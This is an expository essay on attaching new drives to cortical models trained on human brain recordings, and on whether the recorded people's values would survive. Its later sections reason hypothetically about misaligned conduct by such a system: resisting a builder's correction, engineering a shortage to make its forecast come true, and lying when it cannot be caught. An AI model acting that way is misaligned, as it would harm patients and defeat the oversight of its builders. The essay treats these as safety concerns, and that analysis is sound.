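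A more flexible version would give the network an input for rewards in general. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, built something like this for a simulated human figure, using about 29 hours of recorded human movement to guide its practice. Their network, Meta Motivo, learns a form of successor representation in two parts. B(s) describes a situation s, and F(s, a, z) summarises where an action a leads. To set a new reward r, the user scores n sample situations and calculates

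z = (1/n) Σ_i r(s_i) B(s_i).

The network takes z as an input and, without changing any connections, chooses the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z. Because F depends on z, it predicts where an action leads if the figure then keeps pursuing the new reward. The successor agent at the fork could not make this prediction.

Across 45 rewards, Meta Motivo scored 61% as much as programs trained from scratch on each one, and a larger version scored 72% as much. Fifty human judges thought the original version and those programs did the intended task about equally often. They found Meta Motivo's movements more natural in 83% of comparisons and the other programs' movements more natural in 4%. So a model can take on new rewards immediately and still move like a human, though it earns less reward than programs trained for each one.

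Meta Motivo did badly on rewards far from its human recordings, such as those for moving along the ground. It also senses only its own body, so it couldn't have found a charger. *P-BFM* (2026) notes that later models of this type still did not perceive the terrain. A cortical model would have a further disadvantage because a network fitted to people has only ever had human drives as input, whereas Meta Motivo practised with a huge variety of z.

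### New values on a frozen cortex

In value replacement, the builder keeps the network that predicts cortical activity and discards whatever it learned about values in the striatum. A new value network reads the cortical activity, receives a reward when the battery charges, and learns which patterns tend to come before charging. It can learn quickly because the cortical model already has patterns for sockets and cables.

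The new values then have to influence behaviour. One simple way is to let the cortical model propose actions and reweight the proposals:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the unmodified model would choose action a, Q(a) is the new value of that action, and λ determines how much the old behaviour counts. Suppose the unmodified model, entering a kitchen, would go to the tap 98% of the time and the charger 2%. Charging is now worth 1 and water 0. The system picks the charger about 5% of the time with λ at 1, 53% with λ at 0.25, and more than 99% with λ at 0.1. But no value of λ will produce an action that the unmodified model never proposes, such as pushing a plug into its own hip.

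Freezing the cortex also preserves the values stored in it. In Baltz and colleagues' study, mice needed a working orbitofrontal cortex to learn sugar's new value, so a builder might let that region keep learning and freeze the rest, although nobody knows whether that would be enough.

### Letting the whole model relearn

If no connections are frozen, rewards can change any of them, and the system can learn to plug its hip into a charger in a simulated world. The builder has to supply the learning rule. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, mention a similar proposal by Park and colleagues to distil a network from a model trained on neural data and then refine it in a body.

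Training on a new drive could make the model forget skills it already has, especially those it doesn't use until later in training. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, gave a simulated robot arm four tasks to do in a row, starting with hammering in a nail. The arm could already do the last two. While it practised the first two, it lost the skills it would need later, and it ended up no better than an arm trained from scratch. Similarly, the recharge system might spend its first weeks in a flat, learning to use the charger, and have forgotten how to get around town by the time it went out.

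Rehearsal largely solved the problem. Wołczyk and colleagues stored situations that the original arm could handle, and penalised the new arm for acting differently in them. The new arm then completed all four jobs 80% of the time.

Another method penalises the learner for departing from the original's behaviour in whatever situations it currently meets. This worked best in the dungeon game NetHack, where it raised a network's score from about 5,000 points to over 10,000, while ordinary relearning made the network worse. But it failed on the robot arm, because it kept the arm close to the original's useless behaviour on tasks the original had never learned. A person's behaviour beside a charger would be just as poor a guide for the recharge system, so rehearsing selected old situations looks more suitable.

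### Rearing a model with recordings as a second target

A reared model starts with random connections and the battery drive already on. Its designers reward it for staying charged, and also for having internal activity that resembles human recordings made in similar situations. Kapitonova and Ball tried the nearest thing to this with recordings from the motor cortex of three macaques reaching for targets. They trained networks to move a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles by minimising

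L = L_reach − αρ,

where L_reach is the error in reaching, ρ measures how well the network's activity correlates with the monkeys', and α sets how much that matters. (They phased in α at the start of training.) The finished networks needed no neural data.

The recordings made the arm more accurate than training on the task alone in all 18 comparisons, which covered two kinds of network, three monkeys and three sets of targets. The typical error fell by 11 to 73%. However, training on the monkeys' hand movements instead of their neurons worked nearly as well, so filming the monkeys could have provided much of the same benefit. The hand movements gave the lowest error in eight of the comparisons, and the neural recordings did in the other ten.

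Kapitonova and Ball also matched recordings to the wrong reaches. On the targets used in training, this made the arm less accurate than using no recordings in three of six comparisons. Someone building a recharge drive would face a similar problem, because no human recording corresponds to a low battery. Pairing low-battery moments with recordings of thirst might be a mismatch, so leaving them unpaired would probably be safer.

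Work on vision gives another reason for caution. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) found that training networks on monkey recordings alongside an image task made them more robust. But in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), shuffled recordings raised accuracy as much as real ones, though real ones protected better against images designed to fool the network.

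A theoretical result suggests that the recordings will matter less the longer the system lives. Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, analyse a simple linear learner that has both brain data and examples of a task. Even unlimited brain data are worth only a fixed number of extra examples,

v = σ²(d − k)² / (dm²).

Here σ² is the noise in the task, d is the number of input dimensions, and k is the number of those dimensions that the recorded activity responds to. The misalignment, m, measures how much the task depends on things that the recorded activity does not respond to. Doubling m cuts the value to a quarter. The fixed bonus becomes negligible as the learner gathers millions of examples of its own.

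In this model, brain data help the learner identify which inputs it can ignore. This could be a problem for a new drive, which may depend on those inputs. For example, people mostly ignore the tiny light on a charger, but it could be the most important input to the recharge system. Real brains and networks are not linear, so the formula is at best a rough guide.

The drive also shapes a network's internal activity. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained virtual fruit flies with the same body, network and surroundings but 20 different exploration drives. In real flies, activity in one brain region weakly predicts whether the fly will turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. The virtual flies that best matched both this signal and real turning behaviour had a drive to develop clearly distinguishable behaviours. Some other drives produced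 realistic average turning without the internal signal.

Like Keller and colleagues with their virtual zebrafish, the team used brain recordings only to test the result. If they had also trained the network on the recordings, a poorly chosen drive might have conflicted with that training. A reared model with a recharge drive could have the same problem, because human drives shaped the activity it was supposed to match.

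### What relearning costs

The more of the model the builder lets change, the better it can follow the new drive, but the less reason there may be to use human recordings. For example, if the model always reaches its charger but can no longer follow a conversation, it would have been cheaper to build a system from scratch. Even if the model keeps its knowledge, it might lose the patience or humour of the people recorded.

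The training method affects how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught language models and a robot controller new tasks, either by rewarding their own attempts or by having them copy supplied answers. For the same performance on the new task, learning from reward caused much less forgetting. They could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the original and new models on the new task, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52.

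This suggests keeping the system close to the original model, but a new drive requires it to act very differently when its battery is low. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, help to resolve the conflict. They trained models that handle pictures and text on five tasks in a row. With one common method of learning from reward, accuracy averaged 70% just after each task but only 56% at the end, so learning from reward does not prevent forgetting. Penalising change on the new task slowed learning without reliably protecting the old ones. Luo and colleagues prove that what matters is change on the old tasks:

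loss of reward on an old task ≤ B√(HD/2),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response and D is the average KL divergence per step, measured on the old task. Their own method limits changes to the connections that moved most during earlier tasks. It kept final accuracy at 67% while the model learned new tasks almost as well.

For the recharge system, this means letting its behaviour change when the battery is low and penalising changes in how it reads a map or comforts a friend. The builder can also rehearse the original recordings, whereas Luo and colleagues assumed that the old data were no longer available. But rehearsing every recorded situation would also preserve the habit of going to the tap, so the builder has to leave out the situations where thirst mattered. Some of these will be hard to recognise. For example, a person may suggest meeting in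 a café partly because they expect to want a drink.

A builder who adds several drives in turn has to choose an anchor for each one, meaning an earlier version of the model that the learner must stay close to. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared different anchors and found that the version from just before the current task worked best. The original pretrained model worked worst, though still better than no anchor, probably in part because it had never learned the tasks in between. But if a builder always anchored to the latest version, the model could gradually lose the recorded people's character through small changes that each looked harmless. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a language model's abilities still drifted as its developers added training environments, even in an order chosen to limit forgetting.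 The developers added a distillation stage to restore the balance, and a builder could keep an untouched cortical model as a teacher for the same purpose.

### Four tests of the new drive

Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of brain models to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as predictions of activity. A test of a new drive should include both the behaviour and the disturbances. The thresholds suggested here are judgement calls, and a builder should fix them before seeing any results.

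In an *outcome devaluation* test, the system first trains with two kinds of charger, red and blue, until it uses them equally. In another room, it then learns that red chargers now overheat the battery. Finally, it returns to the flat with a low battery and both chargers disconnected, so that it can't learn anything more from using them. It passes if at least nine of its first ten choices are blue. A further check fills the battery through a panel in the back. If the system still goes to the charger as often as before, it may be tracking how recently it charged rather than how much charge it has.

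One test is to *create a need never met in training*. The system learns where a fan is while the module's overheating signal stays at zero, and then the experimenter turns the signal on. The system passes if, before the fan has ever cooled it, it goes to the fan much more often than it did with the signal at zero, and more often than it goes to an equally familiar lamp. The lamp controls for the possibility that the new signal might just make the system more active. If the system seeks the fan only after cooling down there once or twice, the drive works through incentive learning, which is slower but may be acceptable. Input substitution would fail this test because the network has no input for overheating.

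To *set old and new drives against each other*, the tester can put a charger at one end of a room and a glass of water at the other, and run trials at different battery levels. The system passes if it chooses the charger more often as the battery runs down, and if replacing the water with an empty glass changes how often it chooses the charger by less than five percentage points. The tester should randomize the order of the battery levels and allow time between trials, since Richman and colleagues' mice tended to repeat their last choice. The builder meant to keep some old drives. If the wish for company is one of them, the tester can find the battery level at which the system leaves a friend for the charger, and compare it with the level that the module's settings imply.

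The tester can *switch the module off* by holding its output at the level for a full battery. Cutting the connection would be a different test, because the model may depend on receiving some signal, as adult mice depend on their AgRP neurons. Stored values take time to fade, so the tester should let the system make a fixed number of unrewarded visits to the charger before judging the result. The system passes if it then visits the charger no more often than a similar piece of furniture, has not gone back to seeking water, and does everything else as well as before.

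Recharging is unusually easy to test in this way because no recorded person ever did it. If a system kept visiting friends with its sociability module off, the habit might have come from training with the module or from the recordings. The builder could find out which by training a second copy on wrong rewards, as Li and colleagues recommend.

### Comparison with tests for brain emulation

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes tests for a computer model of a particular person's brain. Some compare the model's activity with the brain's, for example how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. Others are standard psychological tests of planning, language or memory, along with questions about the person's past. A good score means a close match to the original person, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia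 should have dyslexia too.

Linssen and Koene's list contains no test of drives. They expect a person's needs, desires and goals to shift after leaving a biological body, but they treat the shift as a confound in the comparison and suggest testing straight after the upload to reduce it. Someone replacing thirst is trying to produce that shift. A system that still wanted water would be more faithful to the recorded people but would fail the test with the glass.

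Their cognitive tests could still measure what relearning had erased, if the builder ran them before and after attaching the drive. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that average scores can hide large losses, so the builder should look at each ability separately. For example, Luo and colleagues' method raised one model's average over 11 general tests from 59.5% to 64.3%, but its score on questions about everyday scenes fell from 68% to 49%.

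Such tests also assume that the person taking them will try. Linssen and Koene mention carelessness and faking as problems with human test-takers, and new drives could make carelessness much more common. A volunteer repeats a list of numbers partly to please the examiner or to avoid looking foolish. A system with a weaker wish for approval, or a nearly empty battery, might do badly at a task it could still do well. Before concluding that relearning has erased an ability, the builder should repeat the test with a reward the system now cares about, such as a little charge for each correct answer.

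## Whose motives the combined system would have

A system could reach its charger every time, keep all its old abilities and still be dangerous to the people around it. The tests of a new drive don't show what the system would do to someone standing between it and the charger. That depends partly on how much of the recorded people's concern for others still influences it.

### Why people expect a copied brain to be safe

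Some researchers who worry about advanced AI have hopes for *whole brain emulation*, a computer model that reproduces one person's entire brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon called emulation an unstable resting point that might still help people build safe AI. A faithful emulation of a kind and sensible woman should have her affections, her conscience and her ability to reconsider a bad decision, because it contains whatever produces those things in her. Its makers wouldn't have to define kindness or work out how to program it. They could run many fast copies of the emulation to work on making other AI systems safe.

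Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objects that this argument needs the whole brain. Care, love and wisdom presumably depend on the steering systems, so the argument doesn't apply to a working cortex without them. He also expects a working cortex to come first, partly because it is much easier to check whether a model solves problems than whether it gets angry at the right times.

Mistakes would also matter most in the missing parts. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* describes the structures below the cortex as especially important to values and harder to model accurately. If emulation teams fill these gaps by trial and error, as Benson-Tilsen expects, they will tend to make the emulation useful before they make it good, because goodness is harder to measure. He imagines an emulation that behaves like a human for 30 seconds but slowly becomes more alien, because its makers trained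 its learning rules to be effective without matching them to human ones.

A cortical model trained on recordings and given a new drive module is close to what he describes. Its builder couldn't argue that the system was trustworthy on the grounds that a human brain is, and would need separate evidence about the module and about how it and the cortical model behave together.

Even a complete emulation might not deserve trust. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, notes that people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak, whereas small chemical changes, such as those from antidepressants, alter emotion and behaviour. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore be coherent and recognisable but have a different personality. At worst, according to the memo, it could be "effectively drunk or insane". The memo also argues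 that developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have put far more effort into testing the language model. The comparison with drugs suggests that an emulation could convince the person's friends in conversation and still differ from the person in ways that matter. It is less alarming than it sounds, though, since most people who take antidepressants remain as kind as they were.

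### The share-price drive

Byrnes worries about what people would do with an emulation they understood. He would welcome an emulation of a smart, nice adult that people could run but could not interpret, or alter without breaking it. He doubts that anyone can build one without first learning how the brain's algorithms work. With that knowledge, someone could train a new version with ten times as many cortical neurons and replace all its innate drives with a drive to maximise a share price. A secretive and careful project might refrain, but Byrnes expects others to try such things once the methods are public.

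A model trained on recordings could pose this risk even if its builder did not understand how the cortical part works, because the builder might still be able to change the drive module in an afternoon.

Byrnes would therefore like neuroscientists to work out the hypothalamus and brainstem first, particularly the circuits behind human social instincts, and the cortex much later. If neuroscientists worked out the cortex first, developers would have powerful learning algorithms but wouldn't know how to add compassion, even if they wanted to.

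Byrnes thinks research is going in the wrong order. He says almost all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and ask how reward changes what a brain has learned. Few ask how the brain calculates the reward. He estimates that the steering subsystem has a few thousand distinct neuron groups and thinks laboratories carefully characterise about ten more each year, so the work would take centuries at that rate. He hopes to speed it up with *connectomics*, the mapping of connections between neurons. A map of the hypothalamus would show innate circuits, whereas a map of the cortex would mainly record what one animal had learned.

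Benson-Tilsen is sceptical, because a map of the whole brain would include the cortex, and others could use it to build capable systems with no human values. But if recordings can produce a working cortex that nobody understands, holding back research on cortical algorithms would offer less protection than Byrnes hopes, and understanding the social drives would be even more urgent.

### Two predictions about the old values

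The cortical model may still contain some of the recorded people's values when the builder attaches a foreign drive. Researchers disagree about whether learned values survive long exposure to a different reward.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes divides learning in a brain-like system into two processes. One acquires facts, such as the name of Uganda's capital. The other changes desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. While the second process runs, desires match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. A system that gets its reward from human praise might learn to extort it. On this account, new drives would gradually rewrite the brain model's human values. This prediction assumes that desires keep updating, that the system keeps meeting situations where the old values and the new reward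 disagree, and that nothing in the drive module supports the old values.

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, leads to a different prediction. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations, such as a child's pull towards juice when a carton is in view. Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it, but the child need not come to want reward itself. Shards also influence what the child does next, and so which rewards arrive later. Established values can therefore steer a person away from rewards that would change those values. Byrnes accepts that this happens, and gives the example of someone who never smokes because they don't want to become addicted, so nicotine never changes their desires.

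Trying something doesn't always change a person's values either. In an example from *peligrietzer's shortform*, someone takes ketamine before studying mathematics. The drug directly reinforces the decision to take it, but the person also learns how it affects their studying. Because they already wanted to study well, they decide not to take it again.

Turner thinks some values are more likely to last than others. *Robustness of positive values* recommends giving an AI a wish to protect and help people, rather than an aversion to killing them, because the wish "can chain into itself across time". Someone who wants to help people next year has a reason to stay helpful until then, which someone who merely dislikes killing may lack.

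The self-protection prediction depends on three premises of its own. The old values must be strong enough to control behaviour when the new drive arrives. The system must be able to avoid experiences that would change those values, or recognise what it would lose by having them. And the experiences it seeks must reinforce the values that led it to seek them.

Human decency seems to count against the first prediction. Byrnes imagines an offer to destroy a planet of peaceful aliens, in secret and without consequences, in return for a cup of bubble tea. Most people would refuse. Byrnes explains that the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant, because the steering subsystem responds to it. He also proposes that the circuit that recognises other people in one's thoughts updates only when real people are present, so years of thinking about distant strangers don't weaken it. If he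 is right, part of human compassion is protected from the rewriting he predicts, but that protection depends on circuits that a cortical model would probably lack.

Self-protection has weaknesses too. One reader of Turner's work replied that defending against value change is practical only when the dangerous experiences are rare and predictable. A drive module might send signals all day. Turner's example of *value drift*, a substantial shift in the values that dominate everyday decisions, shows how acting on existing values can lead someone to acquire a new one. An atheist who is dating a believer starts going to church to please him, has rewarding experiences there and eventually converts.

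Shard theory may also tie values too closely to the situations in which people learned them. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, finds that the theory resembles conditioning but leaves out top-down influences. These influences may let people apply a principle such as "never leave a frightened patient alone" in situations where they have never practised it. A new reward could still erode their old values, however.

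The two predictions agree if the builder stops desires from updating and lets the system learn only facts. The old values stay as they were, and the new drive can act only through planning or through direct signals about the system's state. Byrnes thinks switching off all updates to desires is too crude. The old desires would have to cover situations no recorded person ever faced, and nobody can be sure how they would generalize.

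### A nurse with a drive to predict prices

Suppose researchers train a cortical model on cortical recordings from a woman who has been a nurse for forty years. The model runs a robot body in a hospital. The model's drive module contains no human drives and rewards only accurate predictions of market prices. Nobody has built anything like this, so the following is reasoning from the two theories.

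In a hypothetical case, a patient calls out on the system's first morning, while it is working on a copper forecast. The system recognises the laboured breathing, leaves its desk and raises the head of the bed. The nurse did the same thousands of times, and the system has not yet had time to learn that forecasts have any value. This would be *residual kindness*, a form of residual motivation, and both theories allow it.

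The system might not show the nurse's motive to help, however. If the nurse's brain stored most of the value of helping outside the cortex, and the model hadn't picked it up from the recordings, the system could explain what the patient needed but stay at its desk. It could also stay there if it planned each action using the module's current rewards.

A few weeks later, the system has learned to value forecasts. The market opens at nine, just as patients need help with breakfast. The system sets off for the ward, turns back, and does neither job well. This *inner conflict* resembles that of the hamsters whose two clocks promoted activity at different hours. It may be unpleasant to watch, but it lets the staff see that the system has two motives.

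Later, the system spends an hour with a patient who manages a copper mine. It adjusts his pillow, listens well and asks gently about his work, and his answers improve its forecast. The system is using skills learned from humans to serve an added drive, but the conversation could be identical to one motivated by kindness. The staff would learn more about its motives by watching how it treats a patient who knows nothing about any market while prices are moving.

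What happens over ten simulated years depends on whether desires keep updating and on who chooses the system's work.

| | If new rewards rewrite values | If values protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Desires stay frozen | Kindness keeps its original strength | Kindness keeps its original strength |
| Desires update, and the system chooses its work | Kindness fades | Kindness survives |
| Desires update, and the builder assigns only forecasting | Kindness fades, or lies unused | Kindness has less chance to protect itself |

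The theories differ most clearly in the middle case, which is a problem for the self-protection prediction. The nurse's wish to help lasted forty years partly because helping was rewarding. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes two likely sources of such rewards. *Sympathy reward* comes from thinking that a friend feels good, and *approval reward* comes from thinking that a friend thinks well of you. The price module supplies neither. Each time the system helped a patient, it would get less reward than it had learned to expect, so the cached value of helping would fall, as the cached value of company did in the café.

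If the system helped someone once a week for ten years, and each unrewarded occasion removed 1% of the remaining value, the 520 occasions would leave about 0.5% of the original value (0.99^520). The learning rate is invented, but a slower one would only delay the decline. Seeking out patients, which should protect the nurse's kindness, would therefore gradually weaken it. If a missing reward left earlier learning untouched, the kindness could last much longer.

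Kindness could also survive by becoming useful to the new drive. Suppose the system forecasts the price of insulin so that a hospital can stock up before a shortage. According to shard theory, reward for a good forecast would strengthen the thoughts that led to it, including thoughts about patients who need insulin. A builder could encourage this by choosing work in which accurate forecasts help people. But the system might also discover that causing a shortage is an easier way to forecast one correctly. Whether it did so would depend on whether it still cared about the patients for their own sake.

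Self-protection favours whichever values are in control when the system becomes able to foresee changes to itself, whether or not those values are kind. If that happened in the first week, the system might skip forecasting practice to avoid becoming callous, and the builder would see that the drive had failed to take hold. If it happened in the tenth year, the system might resist a builder who wanted to make it kind again. Byrnes points out that people sometimes welcome changes in their own desires, as when they feel they have grown wiser, so such resistance is likely but not inevitable.

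### Protection or false reassurance

Turner argues that an AI's values needn't be perfect, because the stronger its concern for human welfare, the more that welfare counts in its decisions. A system with a tenth of the nurse's concern might still refuse to harm a ward full of patients to make a slightly better forecast. Her professional habits could also help, since a system that automatically checks a dose twice will catch some errors whatever its motive. And if a motive can outlive the drive behind it, as Allport believed, some of her kindness might last without further reward.

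*Value drift threat models* gives a reason not to rely on this. It describes an AI that has learned a thousand shards while training to score well on some measure, one of which happens to match human interests exactly. People would still not be safe, because the shards must fit together in a way that once produced high scores. In the nurse's case, ten years of forecasting would mostly weaken kindness where it interfered with forecasts. The remaining kindness might appear when it didn't interfere, but fail when a patient's interests conflicted with forecasting a price.

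Byrnes has a similar concern about human social drives in general. He fears that desires about future outcomes, such as a correct forecast, might in the long run override desires to be honest or helpful in the present. He has also wavered on whether human honesty depends on some chance of getting caught. The nurse worked among colleagues who could have noticed a lie. A system much more capable than everyone on the ward could lie with almost no risk, and the recordings would not show how she would have behaved with that much power.

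The system's resemblance to the nurse could make all this harder to notice. Her former colleagues would recognise her jokes and the way she sat on the edge of a bed, and might trust the system with decisions they would never leave to a trading program. Those mannerisms could outlast her concern for patients by years, because the price module would do little to change them. Early good behaviour would be weak evidence about the module, since programs trained on records of competent behaviour can perform well even under the wrong reward.

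Residual kindness therefore looks like a temporary safeguard. It might reduce the harm from a badly chosen drive during testing, but it would be a poor reason to give the system more power or to stop testing after a good first month. The kindness would have a much better chance of lasting if the module also contained working versions of sympathy and approval reward, because helping people would then stay rewarding. Both would probably be necessary, since Byrnes thinks a powerful system with sympathy alone might put everyone on heroin drips to keep them happy. He thinks people avoid such extremes partly because approval reward leads them to respect what others want. He has only a proposed sketch of how either works in the human brain, so a builder who wanted to preserve the nurse's kindness would have to start by studying the parts of her brain that the recordings missed.
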